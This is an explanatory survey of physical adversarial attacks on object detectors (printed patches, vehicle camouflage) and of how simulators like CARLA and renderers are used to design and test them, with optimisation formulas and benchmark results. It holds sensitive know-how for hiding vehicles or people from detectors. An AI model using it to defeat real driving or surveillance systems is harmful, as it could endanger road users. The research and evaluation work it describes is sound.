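# Testing physical adversarial examples in simulators and renderers

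## Physical adversarial examples and why they are tested in simulation

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In a physical adversarial example, the alteration is made to a real object, for example with a sticker, a printed shirt or a coat of paint whose pattern causes a model to fail when a camera or another sensor observes it. The target is usually an object detector, a model that draws boxes around the things in an image and labels them. Driving and surveillance systems rely on such detectors.

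Building and filming physical adversarial examples takes time and money, and a successful test on a moving car could hurt someone. Researchers therefore do much of the work in software that computes what a camera would record. They need to measure the simulation's errors before they can treat its results as evidence about real objects.

### Digital and physical attacks

Early research on adversarial examples assumed that an attacker could feed data straight into the model. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, pointed out that attackers don't have this access to a robot or surveillance system that takes its data from a camera. They altered images slightly, printed them on an office printer, photographed the printouts with a phone and gave the cropped photographs to an image classifier. The classifier still mislabeled a large fraction of them,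 although the team had not prepared the images for printing.

*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes digital attacks, which change the image after the camera has taken it, from physical attacks, which change the object beforehand. A digital attacker can set every pixel separately, but a physical attacker chooses only a surface, and the light, the distance and the camera then determine the pixels.

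Most physical attacks take one of two forms, which *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark for autonomous driving, lists as patch-based and camouflage-based. An adversarial patch is a flat printed pattern on or near an object. *Talk Proposal* (Cornelius, Martin and colleagues, 2019) shows one on the front of a T-shirt. A detector labelled the wearer a bird with 98% confidence, and correctly labelled a person without the pattern with 99% confidence. Adversarial camouflage covers the surface of a three-dimensional object, usually a vehicle. For example, a paint scheme over a car's doors, roof and bonnet could cause a detector to miss the car from any side. Camouflage has to work on curved surfaces and in views where half the pattern is out of sight, problems that a flat patch mostly avoids. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that other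 attacks use projected light or shadows and need no contact with the object.

### From a surface pattern to a decision

Suppose someone wants a detector to miss a parked car. The pattern begins as an image file, which a program adjusts until the detector fails on digital test images. A printer or painter transfers the file to the car. Light falls on the surface, and the material reflects part of it towards a camera. The camera turns that light into numbers, software corrects and resizes the picture, and the detector returns its list of boxes. In symbols:

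y = f(c(r(T, s)))

Here T is the texture (the colours on the object's surface), and s is the scene conditions (the object's shape and position, the sun, the weather and the camera position). The function r describes how light travels through the scene, c is the camera and its image processing, f is the victim model and y is its output. A digital attack adds a disturbance δ directly to the finished image, so δ does not pass through r or c, and the model computes f(c(r(T, s)) + δ).

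The formula starts after printing, so in a physical test T is the set of colours that the printer laid down. These differ from the colours in the file, and the difference can decide the result. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the print-and-photograph experiment of Kurakin and colleagues with six images and finds that two standard digital attacks failed after printing, with the classifier labelling the photographed printouts correctly. When the researchers computed the attack from the model's outputs on the photographs, accuracy fell to zero in many cases, but the same patterns worked poorly as digital files. Six images tested on different equipment cannot overturn the earlier finding, but they do show that a pattern can work well on paper and poorly as a file, or the reverse. Designers commonly add a non-printability score, which penalises colours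 that a printer cannot reproduce.

Material matters for a similar reason. *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing* (Perla, Zhang and Mahdavi-Amiri, 2026) describes the bidirectional reflectance distribution function, which graphics programs use to represent how a point on a surface reflects light from one direction into another. Matte paper and lacquered steel reflect light differently, so the same pattern produces different images on the two, especially near highlights.

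*Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compares attacks on a scene with attacks on its image. It simplifies the chain from scene to classification to Z = f[r(X)], where a renderer r turns the scene X into an image for the classifier f. Both kinds of attack were limited in how far they could change any pixel. Against one classifier, attacks on the image succeeded 99.6% of the time, while attacks that altered only the lighting succeeded 14.2% of the time and attacks on the material 3.4%. Changing the direction in which the surface faces worked in 88.4% of cases, but the program could set that direction separately for every pixel, which gives almost as much freedom as editing the image. A painted texture probably lies between these extremes, because it has thousands of adjustable colours but each affects the image only through the scene's geometry and lighting.

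### What the software computes

A renderer computes an image from shapes, materials, lights and a camera. *Differentiable Rendering* (Kato, Beker and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure for an object whose surface consists of triangles. The program projects the triangles onto the image plane and finds the nearest one covering each pixel. It then uses the material and surface direction at that point in a reflection formula to calculate the colour. The surface colours usually come from a texture map, a flat image wrapped around the object, with cuts and seams where the surface will not lie flat. A camouflage attack edits this texture map, which is the T of the formula. The renderer replaces r and, because it normally produces a finished picture from an idealised camera, most of c.

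A differentiable renderer replaces the same links and also computes how each pixel would change if a texture, shape or light changed slightly. An optimisation program can use these rates of change (gradients) to work backwards from the model's answer to a better pattern. The renderer selects the nearest triangle in an all-or-nothing step that has no useful rate of change, but the colour calculation that follows is smooth. The main technical difficulty of the method therefore arises when shapes move, and attacks that alter only the texture avoid it.

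Game engines such as Unreal Engine render in real time and add tools for motion, weather and interaction, so they supply r, a simple c and a convenient way to set s. The driving simulator CARLA runs on Unreal Engine 4. *CARLA* (2017), the paper that introduced it, describes a server that runs and renders the world and a client that sends commands and receives sensor readings. A researcher can pass those readings to the victim model as if they came from a real camera.

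A physics simulator computes how s changes from one moment to the next, but produces no pixels. *ComFree-Sim* (2026), which presents a physics engine for robotics, describes three stages that most rigid-body simulators repeat at each time step: find which bodies touch, calculate the contact forces and resulting velocities, and move the bodies accordingly. Physics matters a great deal in a closed-loop test, where the victim model's output steers a vehicle and so changes the next image, but it matters little when a camera photographs a parked car.

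These programs supply images to the victim model f but do not replace it. The model is typically the same network that would process real photographs, but it is uncertain whether the simulated images resemble those a real camera would have captured.

### Three ways to test

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between physical tests, tests that insert patterns into real photographs, and tests in fully simulated scenes.

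| Method | Cost | Repeatability | Safety | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build and film the object | High for every new pattern or condition | Poor outdoors, better in a laboratory | Dangerous if the model controls a vehicle | Every link is real |
| Edit real photographs | Low once the photographs exist | Exact | No physical danger | Real background, approximate pattern |
| Simulate the scene | High to build varied scenes, low for each further test | Good if the engine runs deterministically | No physical danger | Every link before the model is approximate |

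*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) describes a large build-and-film test. The team designed 60 patches, a circle and a square for each combination of ten object categories and three detectors. Each patch was meant to make a detector report an object that was not there, such as an apple or a suitcase. The team printed the patches ten inches across and gave them to 20 volunteers, who took 1,011 photographs of them with phones in public places during the summer of 2019, with a median of 15 per patch.

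The team also pasted the same patches digitally into existing photographs, which allows a comparison. They counted a targeted success when the detector reported the intended category at the patch with more than 30% confidence. For patches facing the detector they were designed against, the rates were:

| Detector | Pasted digitally | Printed and photographed |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% |
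| SSD | 23% | 6% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% |

A good part of the drop in targeted success comes from patch size rather than from the move to physical patches. The pasted patches filled 5 to 25% of the image and the photographed ones generally about 2%, and larger patches worked better in both sets. Among patches that filled less than a tenth of the image, those for Faster R-CNN had a higher targeted success rate in photographs (15%) than when pasted (7%). If any false detection at the patch counts as a success, the rate for these small patches still fell, from 80% pasted to 41% photographed. Patch size may explain some of that drop too, since even within this group the photographed patches tended to be smaller.

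The confusion arises because the volunteers chose their own distances and angles. Only 1.5% of the photographs show a patch at a severe angle, and annotators had to judge that category afterwards by eye. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, add that the patches in the collection are fixed. Anyone who wants to test a new pattern, or the same pattern in rain, has to print and photograph again.

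In *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020) show why physical tests need the control a laboratory gives. They fixed a camera in front of a green vase, locked its focus, exposure and white balance, and recorded 500 frames under each condition. With the vase five inches behind a patch that was left untouched between recordings, the detector found the vase in 20 frames under a halogen bulb and in all 500 under an LED bulb. Without a patch, the counts were 404 and 500 respectively. If changing the bulb can make a strong attack useless, two teams that film their objects under different lighting cannot tell whose pattern is better. Hingun and colleagues make the same complaint about the published literature, where angles, distances, lighting and printers vary from paper to paper.

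Researchers can compare patterns under the same conditions by editing each one into the same real photographs. The background, traffic and camera noise are real, but the added pattern can look unrealistic. Liu and colleagues show an example in which a patch pasted onto a shaded pavement has no shadow on it. More careful methods, including the REAP benchmark, estimate the perspective and lighting where the pattern will go and apply them to the pattern before inserting it.

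Simulation lets researchers change one factor while keeping everything else fixed. Lian and colleagues used CARLA to test 23 published attacks against 48 detectors with the same camera positions, weather and sunlight, in more than 8,000 evaluations. No team could do that with printed objects. Hingun and colleagues object that building a varied set of digital scenes takes a lot of labour and that the method compromises heavily on realism. The objection is fair, but it applies more to some conclusions than to others. Tests on a rendered street can rank two patterns correctly and still give the wrong success rate for both.

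Even in a simulator, repeating a test exactly takes some care. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) warns that game engines are designed for performance and seldom produce identical results from identical starting conditions. In CARLA's synchronous mode, the server waits for a signal from the client before each step. *SELMA* (2022), which describes a driving dataset recorded in CARLA, reports that combining this mode with a fixed step length makes the physics reproducible.

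### Generating an attack and verifying one

Papers often use a simulator both to help design an adversarial pattern (generation) and to test how well an existing pattern works (verification), without separating the two jobs.

Cornelius and colleagues used CARLA both to verify an existing pattern and to design a new one. They had first made their T-shirt by designing a pattern digitally, printing it and testing it in the real world, often with several rounds of revision. When they transferred this pattern to a pedestrian in CARLA, the detector again reported a bird with 98% confidence, though only from a limited set of camera positions. They then designed a new pattern inside CARLA that covered the whole shirt. It worked at a greater distance than the transferred one, with 94% confidence. The 94% figure is weaker evidence about a real shirt because it comes from the simulator that produced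 the pattern. The optimisation may have exploited some peculiarity of CARLA's lighting or pedestrian model, and a test in the same software cannot reveal this.

Experiments on physical adversarial examples differ in where the pattern was designed and where it was tested. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) sorts them this way. It describes the current practice for physical attacks as designing a pattern digitally and then testing a printed copy, and it proposes moving the design stage into the real world as well, using a projector to display each trial pattern on a surface. The benchmark by Lian and colleagues covers only the testing stage, since they imported patterns that other teams had already designed.

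Simulation-based verification is empirical testing, a counterpart to driving on real roads. It covers only the frames that someone rendered, so an adversarial pattern that failed in all of them may still work from a camera position halfway between two that the researchers tried. The term can mislead because "verification" in computer science often refers to mathematical proof, and a proof of robustness covers every input in a defined set.

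## Pasting a pattern into an image or rendering it in the scene

In simulated tests, researchers often render the street first and then paste the adversarial pattern into the finished image, much as they edit real photographs. The pattern then bypasses some or all of the simulated lighting and camera (r and c in the formula above), so the test is weaker evidence about a printed object.

There are four common ways to insert a pattern. A flat overlay copies the pattern's pixels onto part of a finished image, perhaps after resizing or rotating them. A corrected overlay is also added to a finished image, but a program first estimates the perspective and lighting at that spot and adjusts the pattern to match. In placeholder replacement, the researcher renders the simulated scene with a plain green panel in it, then replaces the green region of each frame with the pattern. The fourth method adds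 the pattern to the object's texture map before rendering, so the engine renders it like any other painted surface. These categories overlap, since placeholder systems usually apply a colour correction too.

### A worked example

Suppose a patch has light stripes with a texture value of 0.8, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It hangs on a shaded wall that receives 0.3 of full light. A matte surface reflects light in proportion to both numbers, so the camera records

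0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

A flat overlay leaves the pixel at 0.8, more than three times too bright. (These numbers are light intensities, before the adjustment for screens that most image files include.) The overlay also exaggerates contrast. On the shaded wall, dark stripes with a value of 0.2 come out at 0.06, and the difference between light and dark shrinks from 0.6 to 0.18. The overlay keeps the full 0.6, which gives the detector a much clearer pattern than the wall would.

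If a lamp post stands in front of the patch and covers 30 of its 100 pixels of width, the post hides 30% of the pattern in a rendered image, but a flat overlay covers the post and shows the whole pattern. Darkening the overlay to 0.24 doesn't fix this, because the program also needs the location of the post's pixels.

Finally, if the post is removed and the patch is turned 60° away from a camera some distance away, the patch's width in the image shrinks by a factor of cos 60°, from 100 pixels to 50. If the stripes were one pixel wide before the turn, each pixel now averages a light and a dark stripe. Every pixel then has the value 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the stripes vanish, whereas an overlay that stays 100 pixels wide still shows them.

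| Method | Patch in shade | Post in front | Patch turned by 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat overlay | 0.80 | Pattern covers the post | Full width, stripes intact |
| Corrected overlay | Near 0.24 if the estimate is good | Pattern covers the post unless the program has a mask | Half width if the estimate is good |
| Placeholder replacement | Near 0.24, using the colour of the rendered panel | Post stays if the program masks it | Half width if the corners are right |
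| Texture rendered in the scene | 0.24 | Post stays | Half width |

### Estimating the light in a real photograph

Hingun and colleagues built the REAP benchmark to make corrected overlays practical at scale. They prepared 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 images from Mapillary Vistas, a collection of 20,000 street-level photographs from around the world. For each sign, a program traces the outline, fits an ellipse or a polygon to it and picks reference points. Four points determine a perspective transform that maps a flat pattern onto the sign. Triangular signs have only three, so REAP uses a simpler transform for them, which cannot make the far edge of a patch shorter than the near one. The team inspected every annotation and corrected the wrong ones by hand.

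Two numbers per sign then describe the lighting:

P′ = αP + β

Here P is the pattern and P′ is the version that goes into the photograph. The brightness term β is the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the real sign, and the contrast term α is the distance from the 20th to the 80th percentile. If a dim sign has 20th and 80th percentiles of 0.05 and 0.35, then α is 0.30 and β is 0.05, so a pattern value of 0.8 becomes 0.29 and a value of 0.2 becomes 0.11. These differ by 0.18, as on the shaded wall.

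However, the same pair of numbers applies to the whole sign. If the edge of a shadow crosses the patch, so that the lighting factor is 1 on one half and 0.3 on the other, a texture value of 0.8 should give 0.80 in the light and 0.24 in the shadow. A single average factor of 0.65 gives 0.52 on both halves. The formula also cannot place a bright reflection on just one part of a glossy sticker.

REAP checked its method on 44 pairs of photographs of real signs, with and without a printed patch, by digitally inserting the same patch into the photographs without one. The perspective transform placed the corners with an average error of 1.13, compared with 1.72 from only moving and scaling the patch. The typical error in pixel values was 0.11, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, which is not small compared with a value of 0.24. These checks of corners and colours don't establish that a detector responds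 the same way to printed and inserted patches, so REAP's success rates are still estimates of what printed patches would achieve.

REAP's main finding concerns simpler tests. For comparison, the team built a synthetic benchmark of the kind common in earlier papers: a clean drawing of a sign carries the patch and lands at a random place on a street photograph, with up to 15 degrees of rotation and no lighting correction. They counted a success when a detector found the sign without the patch but missed or mislabelled it with the patch. With a patch ten inches square and 11 types of sign, the success rates were:

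| Detector | Synthetic signs | REAP |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |

The gap narrowed for a much larger attack, a pair of patches each ten by twenty inches. Its success rate was 96 to 100% on the synthetic signs and 82 to 86% on REAP. The synthetic test also failed to show which types of sign were easiest to attack, since their ranking on it bore no clear relation to their ranking on REAP. This is more serious than inflated rates, because researchers who distrust a simulator's percentages often still rely on its rankings.

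The two benchmarks differ in the sign, its position, the perspective and the light, and the team designed the synthetic benchmark's patches on synthetic signs, so the gap in the table cannot be attributed to any one of these differences. Partial evidence comes from a separate experiment in which the researchers removed only the lighting correction from REAP, and the success rate rose by 23 percentage points against YOLOF and 14 against Faster R-CNN. Changing the perspective transform had a smaller effect.

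Results for defended detectors need more caution. Hingun and colleagues used adversarial training, retraining each detector on images with inserted patches. On the full benchmark of 100 sign types, the retrained Faster R-CNN missed 3.1% of signs without a patch and 3.8% with the small patch. The retrained DINO missed 9.4% without a patch and 1.8% with the small patch. A patch should not make a sign easier to find, and the researchers suspect that the detector overfitted to some of the patches. If so, it may have learned to treat an inserted patch as a clue that a sign is present, and a printed patch might not provide the same clue.

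### Green panels and the GARD evaluations

In a simulator, a placeholder can replace much of this estimation. Dynamic APRICOT, a successor to Braunegg and colleagues' collection of printed patches, works this way. According to Liu and colleagues, its makers put green panels into CARLA scenes, measured how the scene changed the panels' colours and applied the same change to the adversarial patches. For example, if the renderer changes a green value of 0.9 to 0.27, the light factor is 0.3, and a patch value of 0.8 should become 0.24. *Scenarios*, part of the documentation for the Armory evaluation toolkit, lists 15 scenes in the dataset, each with three panel shapes, three distances, three heights and three camera angles, for more than 1,000 images.

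Liu and colleagues, of Intel and the non-profit research organisation MITRE, later built a general tool for collecting such data in CARLA. The user writes a configuration file that sets the weather, traffic, pedestrians and sensors. One part of the tool runs the simulation and saves the frames, and another labels the objects in them. In a sample configuration, two pedestrians walk past three fixed sensors (an ordinary camera, a depth camera and a sensor that outlines each object) while the tool records 300 frames. Changing a few weather settings produces the same walk in rain or fog. If a laboratory shares the configuration file and its random seed, others can recreate the dataset without downloading it.

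This control makes it easy to test a defence under slightly different conditions. The team tested a defence that removes patches by blanking out the static background. It removed a patch on a wall while the camera stood still, but mostly failed to do so when the camera moved slightly.

The tool can also stream a pattern onto the green panel while the simulation runs, and CARLA then renders the pattern with the shadows and reflections that fall on it. Liu and colleagues show the same patch as a flat overlay, as a Dynamic APRICOT overlay, which still has visible artefacts, and as a rendered texture. They left a large comparison of how well attacks work under each method to future work, so the pictures show only a difference in appearance.

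They developed the tool under GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. GARD's evaluators used Armory, which according to DARPA (2021) relies heavily on datasets and scenarios that MITRE generated. Armory's CARLA object detection scenario supplies 165 synthetic driving images, each with a green panel and a record of the lighting. The attack software computes a patch, adjusts its shape and colour, and pastes it into the stored image. These evaluations therefore tested pasted patches, although CARLA could have rendered them in the scene.

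Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* gives results for two attack algorithms on an undefended detector, with 20 images in each set. The scores are mean average precision, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

| Images | No attack | Robust DPatch | Adversarial Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street level | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Overhead | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.05 |

Part of the drop comes from detections of objects that aren't there. On the street-level images, the stronger attack raised these false detections from about 4 per image to more than 42. One version of the test adds depth images, and its settings apparently let the attack shift the depth reading by up to three metres in most runs. A flat printed sheet would not normally do that to a distance sensor, so those scores apply to an attacker who has more than a printer.

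Armory's figures also allow a rough comparison between composed and printed patches. The strongest attack on Dynamic APRICOT reached an average precision of 91% for the false object that the attacker wanted the detector to report, compared with 5.7% for the printed patches of the original APRICOT. Most of this difference probably comes from how the patches were designed rather than how they were inserted. The printed patches were fixed years earlier and aimed at three different detectors, while the attack that produced the composed ones had access to the test images and the detector.

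### Rendering the pattern with everything else

Putting a pattern into the engine takes more work. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* describes the steps for a stop sign.

In a 2025 case study, researchers compiled CARLA and Unreal Engine from source code to access a sign's files. They exported the sign's texture as a bitmap, edited it in an image editor and set the sign's material to use the edited file. They then made a separate build of CARLA for each pattern. They say attaching a sticker to the sign as an extra object is quicker than replacing its texture.

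A rendered pattern can still have the wrong brightness. Unreal Engine's "Unlit" material setting displays a texture without applying the scene's lights. A patch with this setting on the shaded wall would again come out at 0.8, although the engine would handle the lamp post and the oblique view correctly.

The file format can cause a similar error. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that connects Unreal Engine to a differentiable renderer. The paper reports that Unreal Engine automatically converts light intensities to sRGB, the usual encoding for screens, on Windows, but saves the raw intensities on Linux servers without a display. The sRGB formula converts an intensity of 0.24 to about 0.53, so the same wall could reach the detector as 0.24 from one machine and 0.53 from another unless the researcher forces both to use the same encoding.

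### Which way the errors push a result

Phute and colleagues argue that placeholder replacement makes tests inaccurate because of errors in the panel's corners and missing light and shadow. They describe current practice too broadly when they write that researchers add patches after rendering, since Liu and colleagues and several others have rendered patches in the engine. The criticism does apply to the GARD datasets and similar ones.

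To replace a green panel, a program needs the positions of the panel's corners in every frame. A two-pixel error at one edge changes the width of a nearby panel 200 pixels wide by 1%, and that of a distant panel 20 pixels wide by 10%. As the camera moves, these errors make the inserted pattern stretch and slide, unlike a sheet of paper on a wall. poloclub's *Method to Compute Green Screen Coordinates* describes this error in some frames of Armory's multi-object tracking videos and provides a program that recomputes the corners from a reference frame. It apparently comes from the same Georgia Tech group as *ALLUDE*, so it is not independent confirmation.

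According to Phute and colleagues, these inconsistencies lead tests to overestimate attacks and underestimate defences, because a real patch would look consistent from one frame to the next. This is plausible when the attacker optimises the pattern using the same faulty corners, because the optimisation can then exploit distortions that a real patch would never undergo. In a tracking test, the sliding also adds false motion. But if researchers designed the pattern elsewhere and only test it this way, the distortion may well make it less effective, and the test would underestimate the attack. A paper that uses placeholders should therefore report how the researchers obtained the pattern, since this affects the direction of the bias.

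Omitting scene lighting has a more predictable effect on an undefended detector. An unshaded pattern keeps contrast that a real surface would lose, and attacks succeeded more often in an experiment that removed REAP's lighting correction. Phute and colleagues likewise warn that a pasted pattern may fail once it is part of a realistically lit scene. Colour correction reduces this overestimate of the attack's success but does not eliminate it, and a correction that made the pattern too dark would cause an underestimate.

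Liu and colleagues describe a defence that searches for patches by their unusual colours, fine detail and strong saturation. A pasted patch that stays bright in a dark street should be easier for such a defence to find than a printed patch, which would darken with its surroundings. A flat overlay may therefore exaggerate both the danger to an undefended detector and the protection the defence provides.

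### Why researchers still use overlays

Pasting a pattern into a photograph keeps the real background, and REAP supplies thousands of different streets. CARLA has ten towns, but Phute and colleagues note that two are missing from the open-source release and another two are nearly identical. A detector may also behave differently on a rendered street than on a real one, even without an attack, and using a photograph avoids that problem.

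Composed patches are also fast to test. Once the images exist, trying another pattern requires only some arithmetic on the affected pixels, without rebuilding CARLA or rendering the scene again. Each team can also compute new patches against each defence. GARD's evaluators probably accepted composed patches because they wanted attacks that adapt to the defence under test, which printed patches cannot do.

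The third advantage is that an overlay makes it easy to calculate how to improve the pattern. In REAP's formula, raising a texture value by 0.1 raises the pixel by α times 0.1, or 0.03 on a sign where α is 0.3. This rate of change, α, is the gradient that an optimisation program needs. Unreal Engine returns a picture without gradients, so an attacker optimising a pattern inside it has to get them another way.

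These advantages apply only to flat patterns. Four corners are enough to place a patch on a sign, but wrapping adversarial camouflage around a car requires a renderer. Liu and colleagues note that Dynamic APRICOT cannot map textures onto three-dimensional objects.

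## Optimising a pattern through a renderer

Game engines such as Unreal Engine do not supply the gradients that make a patch pasted onto an image easy to improve. An attacker designing camouflage for a car needs to know how slightly darkening a spot on the door would change the detector's output. Neural-network software can compute how the output depends on each pixel of the image, but the attacker also needs to know how each pixel depends on the car's texture.

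Some researchers have worked around this by optimising the pattern on the engine's pictures, while others have optimised it on an approximation and used the engine for the final test. This choice affects how to interpret a successful or failed attack.

### From the detector's output to the texture

To use gradients, an attacker expresses the goal as one number, the loss, and reduces it step by step. Suppose the loss L is the detector's confidence that an image contains a car. The attacker needs the rate at which L changes with each texel (a single point of the texture map). The chain rule splits this rate into two factors:

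∂L/∂T = ∂L/∂I × ∂I/∂T

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L with respect to the texture T is ∂L/∂I · ∂I/∂T, where I is the image. The detector supplies ∂L/∂I, and ∂I/∂T has to come from a renderer. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) uses the same rule to fool a classifier by changing an object's lighting or shape.

For example, suppose a surface receives 0.3 of full light, and one texel fills 70% of pixel A and 30% of its neighbour B. Raising the texel by one unit raises A by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and B by 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If the detector's confidence rises by 0.2 per unit of brightness in A and falls by 0.1 per unit in B, then

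∂L/∂T = 0.2 × 0.21 − 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.033.

Darkening the texel by 0.1 should therefore lower the confidence by about 0.0033. This change is tiny, but a texture map can have a million texels, and the program adjusts them all before rendering the object again.

### Optimising for many views at once

A pattern optimised for one image often stops working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises the average result over many sampled conditions. With s again standing for the scene conditions, the attacker looks for the texture T that maximises

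E_s[ log P(y* | r(T, s)) ] − λ E_s[ d(r(T, s), r(T₀, s)) ].

E_s means the average over s, and P(y* | r(T, s)) is the probability the classifier assigns to y*, the wrong label the attacker wants, given the rendered image. T₀ is the original texture, and d measures how different the two rendered images would look to a person. The constant λ sets how heavily the program penalises visible changes.

Because the program cannot average over every possible view, it samples a batch of views at each step, computes the gradient for each and uses the average to update the texture. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 views for three-dimensional objects. Computing a new pose was slow, so they reused up to 80% of each batch in the next, which left at least eight new poses per batch.

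They could calculate the gradients because their renderer was simple. With the pose and lighting fixed, each pixel was a weighted sum of texels plus a constant:

I = Mx + b

Here x is the list of texel values, M holds weights such as the 0.21 and 0.09 above, and b is the background. Standard renderers already compute which part of the texture lies under each pixel, so the team modified one to output this and used it to build M. They had to recompute M and b for every new pose.

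In simulation, Athalye and colleagues made 200 textures, with 20 randomly chosen target labels for each of ten objects. On new poses in front of plain backgrounds, the classifier gave the target label 83.4% of the time on average, although the rate varied a lot between textures. They then made two real objects with a colour 3D printer. For these they added camera noise, changes in lighting and errors in the printer's colours to the sampled conditions. They photographed each object 100 times from different viewpoints:

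| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle (target: rifle) | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball (target: espresso) | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labelled printed copies without the pattern correctly every time. In 2017, these results were important evidence that a pattern designed in a fairly crude renderer could survive printing and work from many angles. They came from two objects and one classifier of that period, InceptionV3, which only had to name the main object in a picture. A detector on a street also has to find the object among many others.

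EOT optimises a pattern only for the conditions in the sample. If the sample contains no rain, the average doesn't measure how well the pattern works in rain. Athalye and colleagues found that covering a wider range of conditions generally required a more visible change to the object.

### Searching without gradients

The simplest way to use an unmodified engine is to change the pattern repeatedly, render it each time and keep the changes that make the detector do worse. This is very slow for detailed patterns. A texture map of 1,024 by 1,024 texels with three colour channels has about 3.1 million values. Changing them one at a time to estimate one gradient for one viewpoint would take more than three days at ten renders a second.

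*Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020), by Wu, Ning and colleagues, made the search practical in CARLA by using a much simpler pattern. Its Enlarge-and-Repeat process scales up a small patch and repeats it across the vehicle. A discrete search then looks for a good patch, which the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes as trying different configurations and arrangements. If a patch had 16 by 16 tiles and eight possible colours, for instance, trying every other colour for each tile in turn would take 1,792 renders, which is manageable on one computer.

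The method needs neither the detector's internal weights nor a differentiable renderer. It also optimises the pattern on images rendered by CARLA itself, which avoids errors from a second renderer's approximations. However, it allows a much smaller choice of patterns, because the same mosaic appears on the door, the bonnet and the roof, even if each would need different colours to fool the detector. If such a search fails, a more detailed pattern might still succeed.

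### Training a network to imitate the engine

In *CAMOU*, Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to stand in for both the engine and the detector by predicting the detector's score for a vehicle with a given camouflage. Because the network was differentiable, they could use its gradients to search for a pattern with a low predicted score.

The search risks finding patterns for which the network's prediction is wrong. For example, the network might predict a score of 0.1 for a pattern that scores 0.7 when the engine renders it. *CAMOU* deals with this by alternating between searching for patterns and training the network on results from the simulator. The predictions should then become more accurate for the kinds of pattern that the search favours.

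*ALLUDE*, by Phute and colleagues, says that Zhang and colleagues used the simulator Unreal Engine 4 to attack the detector Mask R-CNN with a camouflage made of a repeated tile, without using the detector's internal weights. Zhang and colleagues reported that the camouflage hid a vehicle in many test cases and also worked in other environments, on other vehicles and against other detectors.

Liu, Tao and colleagues objected to learned substitutes for a renderer in general, because such networks favour scenes like those in their training data and imperfect training makes their derivatives inaccurate. A network's derivatives can be wrong even when its predictions are close to the right values. If the true score falls from 0.50 to 0.49 as a panel gets darker, a network that predicts a rise from 0.49 to 0.50 is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its derivative has the wrong sign. Checking patterns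 in the simulator exposes bad ones but does not directly correct the derivatives.

### Drawing the vehicle in a second renderer

A differentiable renderer calculates the gradient from the object's shape and lighting instead of learning it from examples. Liu, Tao and colleagues built one in 2018 and kept it fast by simplifying the scene. Their renderer assumes that surfaces are matte, lights are distant, light reflects only once before reaching the camera, and each triangle of the object has a single colour. These assumptions let the team write the derivatives as explicit formulas. The program could handle more than 100,000 variables, whereas an earlier differentiable renderer ran out of memory above 3,500.

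The assumptions fit a car poorly because its paint is glossy and reflects light from the road and the sky. They cause less error for a printed paper sign.

To attack a detector on a street, researchers combine a differentiable renderer with an engine. CARLA supplies a picture of the scene and the camera's position. The differentiable renderer draws the vehicle from the same position with the trial texture, and a program places the drawing over the vehicle in CARLA's picture:

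I = m × r_d(T, s) + (1 − m) × B

Here B is CARLA's picture and r_d is the differentiable renderer. The mask m is 1 where the vehicle appears and 0 elsewhere. The gradient reaches the texture through r_d, and the background stays fixed.

This is a three-dimensional version of the corrected overlay. The pattern correctly wraps around the doors and disappears behind the roof, but one program lights the vehicle and another lights the street. If CARLA would put the car in shade and r_d lights it evenly, the attacker optimises the pattern for a car that is too bright. Measuring how much this matters requires a second test with the finished texture loaded into CARLA.

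Three vehicle attacks from 2022 to 2024 used CARLA together with what Phute and colleagues call a neural renderer. The term is confusing because the well-known Neural 3D Mesh Renderer is a differentiable renderer that needs no training, while other researchers use "neural renderer" to mean a trained network.

Full-coverage Camouflage Attack (FCA, 2022) gave each part of the vehicle's surface its own colours instead of repeating one tile. The attacker can put one pattern on the bonnet and a different one on the doors, and use gradients to adjust them all together. The attack needs full access to the detector, which was YOLOv3 for FCA.

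*ACTIVE* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2023) changed how the pattern is applied by using triplanar mapping, which projects a texture onto an object from three perpendicular directions and blends the results according to which way the surface faces. The pattern therefore depends less on how a particular car's texture map is cut and flattened, which makes it easier to use on another vehicle.

Suryanto and colleagues' stealth loss reduces the detection score for every valid class. An attack that lowers only the score for "car" could leave the detector reporting a truck in the same place, and a driving system would still brake for a truck. They also used larger textures and a loss term that favours smooth patterns to make the camouflage look more natural.

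RAUCA (2024), the Robust and Universal Camouflage Attack, also optimised a full texture map with complete access to YOLOv3. It held up better than FCA and *CAMOU* when Phute and colleagues retested all three against a different detector. YOLOv3 dates from 2018, so the original success rates of FCA and RAUCA are mainly of historical interest.

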